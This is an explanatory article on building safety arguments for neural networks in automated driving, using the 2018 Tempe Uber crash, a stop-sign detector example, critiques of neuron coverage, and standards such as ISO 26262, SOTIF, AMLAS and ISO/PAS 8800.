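# Safety arguments for neural networks: test data, robustness, internal representation and failure detection

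## Safety arguments and why neural networks strain them

A safety argument is a structured case, made of claims and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long written such arguments for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. Neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from example data instead of following written rules, now do jobs on which lives depend, such as finding pedestrians and road signs in camera images. A safety argument for a network can draw on four claims: that it performs safely on test data representative of its use, that it is robust to changes in its input, that it represents its task sensibly internally, and that something detects and handles its remaining failures. A convenient example is a stop-sign detector for an automated vehicle, which takes a camera image and outputs the position of any stop sign.

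### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV being used to test an automated driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, and the system then began changing how it labeled her.

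| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | stationary and next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
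| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software never labelled the person walking across the road a "pedestrian". Each time it changed the label, it discarded the object's tracking history, so it repeatedly treated the person as something standing still or moving with the traffic. Uber's engineers had also made no provision for jaywalkers, so the software did not predict that a person away from a crosswalk would cross.

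The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber worried about false alarms, so its engineers had made the system wait one second before braking hard (above 7 metres per second squared). During that second the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator. When the second ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the design did not allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe. The car instead sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator, whose phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, with the car travelling at 39 mph.

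Two other safeguards were missing. Uber had switched off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during automated driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the number of operators per car from two to one.

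This case bears on all four claims, though not equally. On test data, Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, but the design did not reflect that experience. The number of trips is also less reassuring than it looks, because pedestrians were scarce: a one-day count on that stretch found 66, on a road that carried 16,800 northbound vehicles a day. On robustness, the system's label for the woman changed several times in about a second while she kept walking. Failure detection did worst. Nothing in the recorded data suggests that the system treated the changing labels as a warning. Every later automated safeguard was off or delayed, and the human operator was watching television. The link to internal representation is looser, because the investigators traced outputs and design rules and did not look at activations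 inside a network. Still, a scheme that ties crossing to crosswalks poorly represents how people use roads.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Much of what went wrong in the software also came from rules that people had chosen, such as discarding the history, rather than from anything a network had learned. The crash is therefore weak evidence about neural networks. It is better evidence of what happens when nobody has to make a safety argument, because Uber's group had no formal safety plan or safety division at the time.

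### Hazards, claims and evidence

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car driving through a stop sign. Risk combines how often a harmful situation occurs and how bad the result would be. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual formula, exposure times severity. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. This definition allows for some risk, because no argument guarantees that risk is zero. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as a test result, a calculation or a record of a review. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

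Engineers often draw this reasoning in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language. Three boxes are enough for a first example:

- The top box is a goal, GSN's word for a claim: "On city streets in daylight, the detector misses stop signs so rarely that the remaining risk is acceptable."
- Under it sits a strategy, which explains how to support the goal: "Argue from the miss rate measured on images that represent those streets."
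- At the bottom is a solution, GSN's word for an item of evidence: "Report of the final test."

A side box can state the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to work, here city streets in daylight. The drawing is very simple, but it lets a sceptic question each link in the argument. A test report alone can't settle whether the images represent those streets, who decided what miss rate is acceptable, or whether one missed image matters when the camera sees the same sign in dozens of frames.

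### What a neural network is

A network consists of layers of computing units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes on the output. In an image network the early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, as Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) explain in *DeepXplore*, and later ones to parts such as wheels or noses. The weights come from training and are not set by hand. Training starts from arbitrary weights, runs labelled examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces it, many times over. A large network can have hundreds of millions of weights.

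A safety argument depends on keeping three kinds of data separate. Developers use training data to set the weights, tuning data to choose between versions (for instance, how many layers to use or when to stop training), and verification data only to judge the finished network. Machine-learning researchers usually call the tuning data the "validation set" and the verification data the "test set", which confuses safety engineers, for whom validation means checking that a system is right for its intended use. If developers look at the verification results, change the network and test again on the same images, those images have become tuning data.

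### How engineers assure ordinary software

Engineers follow a well-settled routine for conventional safety software. They write down what the software must do, then trace each requirement to the code that implements it and each line of code back to a requirement, which exposes missing features and unneeded code. Other engineers review the code. Testers then run it and measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests exercise. The simplest measure is statement coverage, which reaches 100% when the tests run every statement at least once (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018).

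Pei and colleagues illustrate the value of coverage with a program whose bug appears only when the input equals one particular 32-bit number. Each random test has about one chance in four billion of triggering the bug. A coverage report, however, shows a line that no test has run, which the tester can then inspect. Even with full coverage, a program can still be incorrect.

How much of this work a component needs depends on its integrity level, which is set by the harm its failure could do. Road vehicles use automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) from A to D. Borg and colleagues describe how a team assigns a level by rating how often the hazardous situation arises, how well a driver could control it, and how severe the injuries could be. A common situation that a driver can hardly control and that can kill leads to D. Anything below A needs only normal quality management. Aircraft use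 design assurance levels (DAL) from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where it could be catastrophic. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes. It is assigned DAL D because it only advises and a pilot decides. Higher levels require stricter structural coverage. Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, level C requires tests to run every statement, level B adds every outcome of every decision, and level A adds showing that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own.

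### Why each step loses force

The first difficulty is with requirements. A team can write "the detector shall report every stop sign within 60 metres", but it cannot break that down into requirements detailed enough for a programmer to implement, because nobody can specify what a stop sign looks like in pixels across every kind of rain, rust and shadow. That is much of the reason for using a network. Abrecht and colleagues make the same point about the ODD, which people can describe in terms of weather and road types but which has practically infinite combinations at the level of pixels. The top-level requirement remains, and the training data take the place of the detailed requirements beneath it.

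That also breaks the tracing, because no requirement corresponds to a given weight and no engineer can explain why it is 0.013 and not 0.014. Bezzecchi and colleagues list this among the basic obstacles to certifying networks in aircraft. Reviewers can still read the program that runs the network and find ordinary programming mistakes in it. But that program is mostly arithmetic, which would be much the same in a cat detector. The weights make the network a stop-sign detector, and reviewers cannot interpret them. In a series of workshops, automotive experts in Sweden told Borg and colleagues that the first edition of the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 largely conflicted with the nature of deep networks.

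Structural coverage fails for neural networks because it is too easy to achieve. A network has few of the branches that make ordinary code hard to cover, and every input flows through all the layers. For most of the systems Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input achieved 100% code coverage. A photograph of a blank wall would run nearly all of the stop-sign detector's code without showing whether it can recognize a stop sign.

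### Neuron coverage as a substitute

Pei and colleagues proposed to count neurons instead of lines. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one input in the test set. For a test set T, a threshold t and the set of all neurons N:

NC(T, t) = (number of neurons n in N with output(n, x) > t for some x in T) / (number of neurons in N)

By this measure, the single random input that had covered all the code typically covered under 10% of the neurons, so there was again room to improve coverage. Their tool, DeepXplore, altered images to activate new neurons and to make several networks trained for the same job disagree. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One driving network correctly steered left on a road image but steered right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. These errors are real and useful to find, but the search for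 disagreement helped find them, so the results do not establish that the coverage figure measures how good a test set is.

Later work gives good reason to doubt that neuron coverage is a meaningful measure of testing. One problem is that the score depends on the activation threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) show a toy network of six neurons whose coverage for the same input is 67% at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75. A few inputs can also be enough for a high score. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% coverage, and adds that wrong behaviour still turns up after that point.

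Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the largest test in this group. They took two standard methods for generating adversarial inputs (images altered slightly to make a network err) and added a term that increased neuron coverage. Using eight networks and three datasets (handwritten digits, everyday objects and driving scenes), they generated 2,095 test suites and over 200,000 images. If coverage were a good target, suites with higher coverage should have exposed more defects. Of 64 results, 2 showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and defects found, and 33 showed a negative one. Images also tended to be less natural when coverage was higher. The correlation between coverage and naturalness was negative in 44 of 64 results and strongly positive in only one.

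"Defects" here means successful adversarial attacks, not the faded or half-hidden signs that a detector meets on an ordinary street. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) points out that researchers had also mostly used adversarial inputs to validate coverage measures, so the favourable results are weak evidence about natural images too. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the objective, but they do not call it useless. The replication study *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) confirmed that coverage-driven testing finds fewer defects than methods that follow the network's gradients, but retraining on the gradient-based examples did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven tests had found. Coverage may therefore lead testers to errors they would otherwise miss, even if the score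 itself means little.

Refinements have not fixed the score's problems. Neural Coverage, a 2023 successor, drops the threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs spread. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that adding tests can lower this measure. Two tests that drive a neuron to +10 and −10 give a variance of 100, but adding two more, at +5 and −5, reduces it to 62.5. To avoid this, the designers count a test only if it raises the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in the experiments of Kim and colleagues. The measure also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, surveyed 89 papers and still listed the link between structural coverage and the aims of testing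 as an open problem.

In a safety argument, "the tests activated 98% of the neurons" cannot serve as evidence for a claim about missed stop signs, because nobody has shown that activating more neurons makes such a claim more likely to be true. Measuring coverage of the inputs looks more promising, which returns to the question of which streets, signs and weather the test data contain.

### Faults and functional insufficiencies

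Even with a perfect coverage measure, the ordinary routine would still fall short, because it is meant to find faults and a network can cause harm without having one.

The stop-sign detector can miss a sign in at least three ways. If a memory cell fails and corrupts a weight, the cause is a random hardware fault, which affects one unit at an unpredictable moment. If a programmer swaps the red and blue channels of the image, the cause is a systematic fault, a development mistake that is present in every copy. If the hardware and code are both fine but the network never learned to recognise a sign half covered by a branch, the cause is a functional insufficiency, a limit in what a system can do that leads to harm although nothing has broken.

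ISO 26262 addresses hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, whether the cause is a random hardware fault or a systematic fault. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), addresses hazards from functional insufficiencies in an otherwise fault-free system. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, builds on both.

Abrecht and colleagues describe the chain of events in ISO 21448's terms. A triggering condition, such as a new design of stop sign, meets an insufficiency, in this case a network that was not trained on similar signs. The result is a wrong output, which may lead to hazardous behaviour. If the network mistakes the new sign for a different sign that also requires stopping, however, the car still stops. The damage depends on the rest of the vehicle as much as on the network.

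The Tempe crash resulted mostly from an inadequate specification rather than a system fault. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and it held back braking as its designers had specified. The code would have passed a check against its specification, because the specification itself was the problem. The boundary between the two categories is not always sharp, since one could call the discarded tracking history a design mistake, and therefore a systematic fault.

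Insufficiencies have many sources, including gaps in the data, brittleness under small changes, and misplaced confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) reviewed the available countermeasures in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* and found that most target only one kind of weakness. They concluded that a safety argument for a complex system will usually need several countermeasures together, which is the reason to base the argument on four claims rather than on a test score alone.

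## Choosing the structure of the argument

The four claims come from a template that Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, drew in GSN for image-recognition networks in vehicles. Without its strategies and items of evidence, the template is a tree of eleven goals:

- G1: The system is acceptably safe to operate.
  - G2: The team developed it according to the standard.
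  - G3: Safeguards prevent, detect and mitigate the faults that remain.
  - G4: The network is unlikely to have systematic faults.
    - G5: The network performs safely on a representative test set.
    - G6: The network uses correct concepts and relations.
      - G8: It uses the essential concepts.
      - G9: It reasons sensibly with them.
        - G10: It includes what experts know about the task.
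        - G11: The rules that engineers extract from it make sense.
    - G7: The network is robust.

Schwalbe and Schels use "systematic fault" more broadly than ISO 26262 does, to include things a network never learned. G4 is therefore mostly a claim about functional insufficiencies, and Schwalbe later switched to the word "insufficiency".

### From the top goal down to the evidence

To support G1 for the stop-sign detector, a team begins with the hazards. The car might drive through a stop sign, or it might brake hard for a sign that isn't there and be hit from behind. The team then lists the network faults that could cause each hazard, a missed sign for the first and a false detection for the second, and structures the argument around those faults.

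G2 concerns how the team worked. Its evidence consists of documents such as review records, labelling guidelines and training logs. Such evidence is strong for ordinary software because long experience has taught engineers which practices prevent which mistakes. For neural networks, the doctoral dissertation *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (Schwalbe, 2022) found little agreed practice and little field experience. Records can show that the team was careful, but they are much weaker evidence that the detector is good.

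For this part of the argument, Schwalbe and Schels recommend splitting a large network into parts, because the effort of arguing about a network rises steeply with its size. Engineers would look for layers in which the network already encodes concepts that people can name, remove weak connections, separate the network at those layers and examine each piece separately. This remains a proposal because their experiment covered only the search for concepts, in this case digits inside a small traffic-sign classifier.

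G4 concerns the finished network and rests on three of the four claims. For G5, the claim about test data, the team argues separately about each source of test cases. Ordinary driving is one source, and Schwalbe also recommends accident databases, near-miss reports and failures from earlier tests. For G7, the claim about robustness, the team argues separately about each relevant type of change to the input, which in this version of the template means adversarial changes.

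G6 is the claim about the network's internal representation. Schwalbe and Schels argue that the space of possible images is too complex for tests alone, so a team also needs evidence that the network works sensibly inside. By "sensible" they mean what experts judge useful or necessary for the task. A network that classifies speed-limit signs, for example, must be able to tell digits apart. For the stop-sign detector, experts might expect the network to represent the octagon, the red face and the lettering (G8), and then ask how it combines them (G9). The team can write down rules in advance, such as "a stop sign is attached to something", and either formally verify that the network follows them or train it to do so (G10). It can also extract rules from the trained network and have experts inspect them (G11).

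G6's reliance on expert judgment is a weakness. A network may work well with features that no expert would list, and finding that its activations represent an octagon does not prove that its output depends on the octagon. Schwalbe and Schels also found that most methods for inspecting a network's representation were qualitative, such as pictures of the pixels that influenced an output. They hoped to add quantitative measures using concept embeddings, which are directions in a layer's activations that track concepts people can name.

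G3, the claim that something catches the remaining failures, is needed even when the case for G4 is strong. If the detector misses one stop sign in 10,000 approaches, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each pass 20 stop signs a day will miss two signs a day on average. Schwalbe and Schels add that people may understand the intended function so poorly that many faults are likely to remain after development. A city may also introduce a sign next year that no current test set contains.

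### Three patterns of failure

The three claims under G4 address three failure modes: poor generalisation, wrong internal logic and instability. The claims are organised this way because engineers can rarely sort a neural network's failures by cause the way they do with ordinary software. The result of training depends on the starting weights, the order of the examples and other chance factors, so engineers usually cannot trace a missed sign to a particular decision or training image.

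Schwalbe therefore sorts failures by the inputs that provoke them. The procedure starts from a reference distribution, a population of inputs on which the network should do well, normally the one the training data was drawn from. Each insufficiency has an associated distribution, a second population on which it causes performance to drop considerably compared with the reference. The difference between the two distributions determines the type of failure.

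In poor generalisation, the inputs on which the network fails differ in a few attributes that people can describe. If few training images show rain, for example, a detector may do badly on wet days. This category also includes a network that already does badly on the reference population. With wrong internal logic, the failures follow a rule. Schwalbe's example is a network that does not connect heads with people and so misses anyone whose head alone is showing, even when the head is clearly visible. Similarly, a stop-sign detector that had learned to look for a junction behind the sign would miss signs wherever a lorry blocked the view of the junction. With instability, the inputs differ in a way that has no meaning to a person, such as a faint noise pattern that changes the output although the picture looks the same.

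The types of failure overlap. Schwalbe concedes that some cases of poor generalisation are closely related to faulty logic, and a detector that fails in rain could belong to either type. The overlap matters little as long as the team finds the failure while checking one of the claims.

Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues (2020), in *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception*, turned each type into a safety requirement and explained why a larger test set cannot replace the other two claims. Testers always interpolate. If the detector finds a stop sign at 40 metres and again at 30, they conclude that it would find one at 35. This assumes that the output does not change abruptly between tested points and that the testers know everything that influences it. Both assumptions are usually reasonable for conventional software, but in a neural network, instability can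 break the first and a hidden cue such as the junction can break the second. G6 and G7 therefore supply the reason to believe that the test score applies to images nobody tested.

Their requirements are also more specific than the older template:

- For test performance, the team describes the operating domain by its relevant attributes, such as weather or how much of a sign is hidden, and argues over each attribute and combination. It needs good results overall and on every safety-critical subset. The combinations multiply quickly: five attributes with four values each already give 1,024.
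- For internal logic, the team checks the concepts the network uses and the reasoning it applies to them. In both cases it can test against a specification or inspect what it extracts.
- For stability, the team considers deliberate attacks, changes to the sensors (a camera that ages or shifts) and realistic noise such as fog or dirt.

Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues limited their example to misdetections by a pedestrian detector and did not specify how much each kind of evidence reduces the risk. The structure helps a team find what it must argue, but not decide how much evidence is enough.

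### Concerns, stages and risk targets

Another structure starts from a list of everything that engineers know can go wrong. Willers and colleagues published nine such "safety concerns" in 2020, and Abrecht and colleagues later expanded the list to fourteen and grouped them by origin.

| Origin | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| The open world | Nobody can specify the operational design domain in full detail; the data cover it insufficiently; it changes over time |
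| Data | Leakage between training and test data; poor labels; biases; a mismatch between the data and the place of use |
| The network | Side effects of design and training choices; unreliable uncertainty estimates; brittleness; incomprehensibility |
| Evaluation | Gaps between intention, specification and implementation; performance measures that ignore safety; unknown behaviour in rare cases |

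Abrecht and colleagues deliberately separate problems from remedies. A sticker designed to fool the network and a sign type missing from the training data can both cause a missed stop sign, but they call for different countermeasures. Conversely, combining several sensors can help with both brittleness and uncertainty. The problems also carry over from one project to the next, whereas engineers must re-evaluate each remedy on every system. Each group of concerns also has natural owners, such as the data engineers or the test team, which is a practical advantage.

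The list also includes leakage and wrong labels, which have no goal of their own in the GSN template, though either can ruin the evidence for G5. If near-identical frames from one drive end up in both the training and verification data, the detector will look better than it is.

A team can also structure the argument to follow the order of the work. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, a method from the University of York, has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. It combines a development process with ready-made argument patterns, which the team fills in with its own results. The team builds the argument as it develops the network, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the reasons for early decisions, such as the choice of training images, at the end of the project.

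Schwalbe objects that AMLAS mainly breaks down existing requirements and does not derive those specific to neural networks. If nobody asks for robustness to fog at the requirements stage, a team may complete the later stages correctly without addressing it. The criticism is fair but mild, because a team can use the three failure modes as a checklist at the requirements stage. AMLAS also has to serve medical and aerospace systems as well as cars, so it could hardly include a complete set of requirements for a camera.

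The remaining option is to start from the word "acceptably" in G1 and state what would make the risk acceptable. One criterion is that the risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means that the team keeps adding safety measures as long as the benefit justifies the cost. Meeting this criterion is not enough on its own. If the best available detector misses one stop sign in 200, its developers may have done everything practicable, but no car should rely on it.

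The team therefore also needs a fixed target. Safety engineers have several ways to set one:

- Minimum endogenous mortality: the new system must add hardly anything to the existing death rate.
- *Globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"): the new system must be at least as safe as comparable technical systems, which is hard to apply where none exists.
- Positive risk balance: automated vehicles must, on average, cause fewer crashes than human drivers.

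A team that has met a numerical target could still ignore a cheap improvement. The argument therefore splits near the top into two claims: the detector meets the target with a stated level of confidence, and the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

The two parts of this split also need different evidence. Work on the training and tuning data can show that the developers kept improving the detector until further effort brought little. Showing that the detector meets the target requires a test on verification data, but that test doesn't show whether the developers could have done better at reasonable cost.

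### Completeness and thresholds

The case for risk targets includes two objections to lists of concerns. First, a list may be incomplete, so a team that has dealt with every item still hasn't established that the risk is acceptable. Second, the items have no thresholds. For instance, nobody can say at what level of neuron coverage a stop-sign detector becomes safe enough.

The history of the list supports the objection about completeness. The list grew from nine concerns to fourteen mostly by splitting and refining old ones, but two concerns were new: the side effects of design and training choices, and the gaps between intention, specification and implementation. Both problems existed in 2020, and a team that followed the original list faithfully could have missed them.

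Abrecht and colleagues reply that unknown influences are a problem for every automated driving system, with or without a neural network. ISO 21448 therefore requires manufacturers to validate that the residual risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to keep watching for new risks once the vehicles are on the road. This is a good reason to use a list despite its gaps, but something other than the list must then support the claim about unknown influences.

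Schwalbe criticises the nine-item list on similar grounds, as a collection of experience without an argument for completeness, and offers the classification by failure pattern as an improvement. Its three categories cover almost any troublesome input because they are broad enough to include both differences from the reference population that people can describe and differences that they can't. A team may therefore know that every failure falls under one of them and still not know that its detector fails on signs half covered with snow.

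Risk targets do not remove the difficulty either. A measured miss rate applies to the population from which the test images came, so a gap in the team's knowledge of the streets becomes a gap in the test set. Dividing the work into stages has the same limit, because a team can be sure it has listed every stage without being sure it has done everything necessary within each. No structure makes the argument complete, but the gaps are in different places, and a reviewer should know where to look for them in each structure.

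The objection about thresholds is harder to answer. A team needs a numerical threshold before it can call any test result good enough, and it can't derive one from the list or the failure modes. It could in principle derive one from a risk criterion such as "fewer crashes than human drivers", but getting from there to a permitted miss rate for one camera component takes a long series of assumptions.

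Combining the structures therefore makes sense. The risk criterion defines "acceptably safe" in G1. The four claims organise the argument about the network and its safeguards, AMLAS supplies much of the process evidence for G2, and the list of concerns gives reviewers specific doubts to raise against each claim. However, the combined document is larger and has more places where two parts can contradict each other.

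### How much to ask of the network

With any of these structures, the team must still decide how much of the safety should depend on the network and how much on the system around it. Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues argue that if any safety depends on a network, the network must either work accurately or reliably signal when it fails. A team that relies on accuracy needs very strong evidence for G4. If it relies on detecting failures instead, it can accept a weaker network but must prove that G3 holds.

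They list places where the system can help. It can clean up or reject an unusual image before the network processes it. It can slow the car gently when the network's own estimate of uncertainty is high. It can also compare the output with another sensor's, or check it for plausibility, because a pedestrian in plain sight does not vanish from one frame to the next.

A map of known stop signs can greatly reduce the risk if it and the detector fail independently. Suppose again that the detector misses one sign in 10,000, and that the map lacks one in 100. Both would then miss the same sign once in a million approaches. But independence is doubtful, because temporary signs at roadworks are missing from the map and may also look unfamiliar to the network. If the map lacks half of the signs that the detector misses, both fail once in 20,000 approaches, so the map only halves the risk. Schwalbe,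 Knie and colleagues raise the same worry about combining several networks, which may be hard to make different enough.

They conclude that verification and validation alone will not give enough confidence in a network. Good development practice isn't enough either while there is little field experience, so an argument should draw on both and on safeguards in the system. This seems right, but the best balance among these depends on the task. A stop sign stays where it is, so a map can provide a fairly independent check. A map can't show a child running into the road, so detecting the child depends much more on the sensors and networks. Safeguards also have to be active, and Volvo's emergency braking was not active in the Tempe crash.

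The guidance from York reflects this division between component and system. AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes a separate eight-stage method, SACE, which sits above AMLAS and covers the whole system in its environment. A team that applied AMLAS alone could therefore produce a sound argument about the detector without showing that the car stops.

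### End-to-end and language-guided driving

These templates mostly assume a vehicle in which one component perceives and another plans. The detector reports a stop sign, the planner brakes, and engineers can count missed signs at the interface between the two. An end-to-end model turns camera images directly into steering and braking and may have no output for stop signs. Engineers can still test whether the car stops, but it might stop only because the car in front did. Looking inside the model may be the only way to tell the difference, so G6 is more valuable for end-to-end models, but it is also harder to support. Schwalbe and Schels preferred to separate perception from trajectory planning partly to keep such an interface. Abrecht and colleagues limit their list to perception networks and note that end-to-end systems bring additional challenges.

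Vision-language-action (VLA) models take in camera images and language, such as a passenger's instruction, and produce driving actions with an explanation in words. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a safety case for one such model, SimLingo. Earlier safety cases covered a pedestrian emergency brake and the trajectory predictor in Baidu's Apollo driving software, but Yu and colleagues argue that the existing patterns overlook a new source of danger: a passenger may tell the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it.

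They began with a hazard analysis and risk assessment, which road-vehicle engineers use to find and rate hazards. They listed five functions of SimLingo, including processing the camera images and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations, such as crossing an intersection, overtaking and reversing. They then worked out what would happen in those situations if a function failed. Such an analysis normally covers only hazards, so they added "safe events", in which the car correctly carries out a harmless instruction.

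The result was two new GSN patterns, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Both divide the claim by driving situation, because an instruction such as "keep going" can be safe on an open road but dangerous at a stop sign. Using both patterns also prevents a team from satisfying the first with a car that refuses every instruction.

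The upper part of the older templates carries over well. Yu and colleagues still start from hazards, break a top goal into smaller ones and end with evidence, and one of their goals concerns the camera, much as it would for a conventional car. The lower part lacks much of what is needed. To show that SimLingo rejects "keep going" at a stop sign, a team would need a representative set of phrasings and scenes, robustness to rewording, and a safeguard in case the model follows the instruction anyway. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and hostile instructions, contradictions between kinds of input, and handling uncertainty to future work.

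Their case study is also limited evidence that the patterns work. It covers one model in a driving simulator, CARLA, and the people who designed the patterns also applied them. One of their reasons for wanting the car to accept safe instructions is that it would otherwise collect too many penalty points, which is a concern about a benchmark score. A better reason would be that a passenger might feel ill and ask the car to pull over.

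Language models complicate the argument further because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and an outside supplier may update the model without notice. The argument would then describe a system that no longer exists. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) discusses these problems for generative AI in general. It proposes reusable templates in which claims stay linked to current measurements, and comparisons with an existing baseline where no correct answer is available. Lee and colleagues tried their approach on a government system for evaluating tenders, so its value for vehicles is unproven. A car maker can avoid part of the problem by fixing the model's weights and treating each update as a new system, but would then have to repeat much of the work of gathering evidence.

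### What to ask about each claim

Whichever structure a team chooses, a reviewer will meet the four claims somewhere in it. For the stop-sign detector they look like this:

| Claim | Usual evidence | First question for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The detector performs safely on test data that represent its use (G5) | Miss rates and false-alarm rates on verification data, overall and for critical subsets such as night, rain and half-hidden signs | How did the team choose these images, and what do the real streets contain that the images lack? |
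| The detector is robust to changes in its input (G7) | Tests with noise, fog, dirt, shifted cameras and deliberate attacks; mathematical proofs for small changes | Who decided which changes to include, and do they match what the camera will meet? |
| The detector represents its task sensibly inside (G6) | Concept embeddings, extracted rules, maps of influential pixels | Does the output depend on the concept, or is the concept merely present? |
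| Something detects and handles the remaining failures (G3) | Tests of runtime monitors, plausibility checks and second sources such as a map or another sensor | Which of the detector's failures would the safeguard miss as well? |

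## Turning a hazard into requirements on the network

A test of the stop-sign detector can support a safety argument only if someone has first decided what counts as a pass. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) worked through that decision for a traffic-sign detector on behalf of BSI, the British standards body. Most requirements in the example are numerical, so a reviewer can check whether each one follows from the one above it.

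### From missed signs to missed frames

The hazard is a car that drives through a stop sign. Engineers first decide how many signs the whole vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. Hawkins does not specify this limit, but if it is one and the car meets 500 stop signs in that distance, the car may miss at most one sign in 500.

The camera sees each sign in many frames, and the network gives a separate answer for each. The system architect therefore has to say how many detections the car needs before it acts, and how close the sign may be by then. The distance depends on the car's top speed and on its braking in the worst road conditions. From this analysis Hawkins derives three safety requirements:

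- SR1: The network correctly detects a stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: Where no stop sign exists, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- SR3: The system places each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

SR2 exists because another vehicle may hit a car that stops for no reason. SR3 exists because a sign meant for an exit road can seem to apply to the main road if the system gets the sign's position wrong.

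Hawkins then turns these into two requirements that developers can check with a standard score:

- MLR1: The mean average precision for stop signs is at least 0.90.
- MLR2: MLR1 also holds over stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration (up to half of the sign hidden) and damage. With three or four levels for each, there are 1,728 combinations.

### What mean average precision measures

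A detector outputs boxes, so testers need a rule for when a box is correct. The usual rule relies on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 40 pixels square and one sits 10 pixels to the side of the other, they share 1,200 square pixels and cover 2,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Testers often accept anything above 0.5. A box that passes is a true positive, a box with no matching sign is a false positive, and a sign with no matching box is a false negative. Two ratios follow:

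precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Recall is the share of real signs that the detector found, and precision is the share of its reports that were right. The detector gives every box a confidence score, and engineers choose a threshold below which the car ignores the box. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted by moving the threshold from high to low. A perfect detector has an AP of 1. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP over all classes of object, such as types of sign.

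### Checking the chain

Suppose a detector finds 90% of stop signs with no false alarms and never finds the other 10% at any threshold. Its AP is 0.90, so it meets MLR1, but its recall is only 90%, so it fails SR1. If the missing 10% are signs half hidden by branches, it fails on the cases the engineers worried about. Even a detector with a higher AP could fail SR1, because AP covers every threshold and the car uses only one.

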